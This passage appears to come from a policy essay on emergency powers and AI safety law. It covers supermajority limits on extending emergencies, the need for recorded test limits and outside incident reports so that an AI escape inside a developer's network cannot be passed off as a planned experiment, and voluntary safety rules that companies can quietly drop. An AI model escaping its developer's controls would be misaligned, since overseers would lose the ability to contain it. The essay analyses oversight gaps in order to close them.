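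Congress might also approve extensions without much thought. After the attacks of September 2001, only one member voted against the authorisation to use military force, so a three-quarters rule would have made no difference that week. It would have more effect later, when people were less frightened and the drawbacks were clearer. A later Congress could also repeal the rule with an ordinary majority and the president's signature. No American statute can prevent that, but legislators would have to repeal it openly, and they could not prolong the emergency by doing nothing.

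A developer could claim that an escape was an authorised experiment, so the law should require developers to record the limits of each test beforehand and let outsiders report incidents. An attack on another company would be hard to pass off as a planned test, but an escape within the developer's own network would be much easier to hide. The evaluators would therefore need direct access to the developer's records.

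The most serious evasion is never to declare an emergency. The Department of War's Barrier Removal Board can already waive requirements that Congress has not put into law, and officials can reach private understandings with companies. The sample clause forbids suspending safety requirements without a declaration, but this helps only if the requirements are legally binding. The September 2026 accord is voluntary, and companies set many of their own testing rules. If a company quietly drops one of those rules because the White House wants it to hurry, it breaks no law and nobody has to declare an emergency. Unless Congress first makes the important safety constraints law, a termination condition would have very little to restore.
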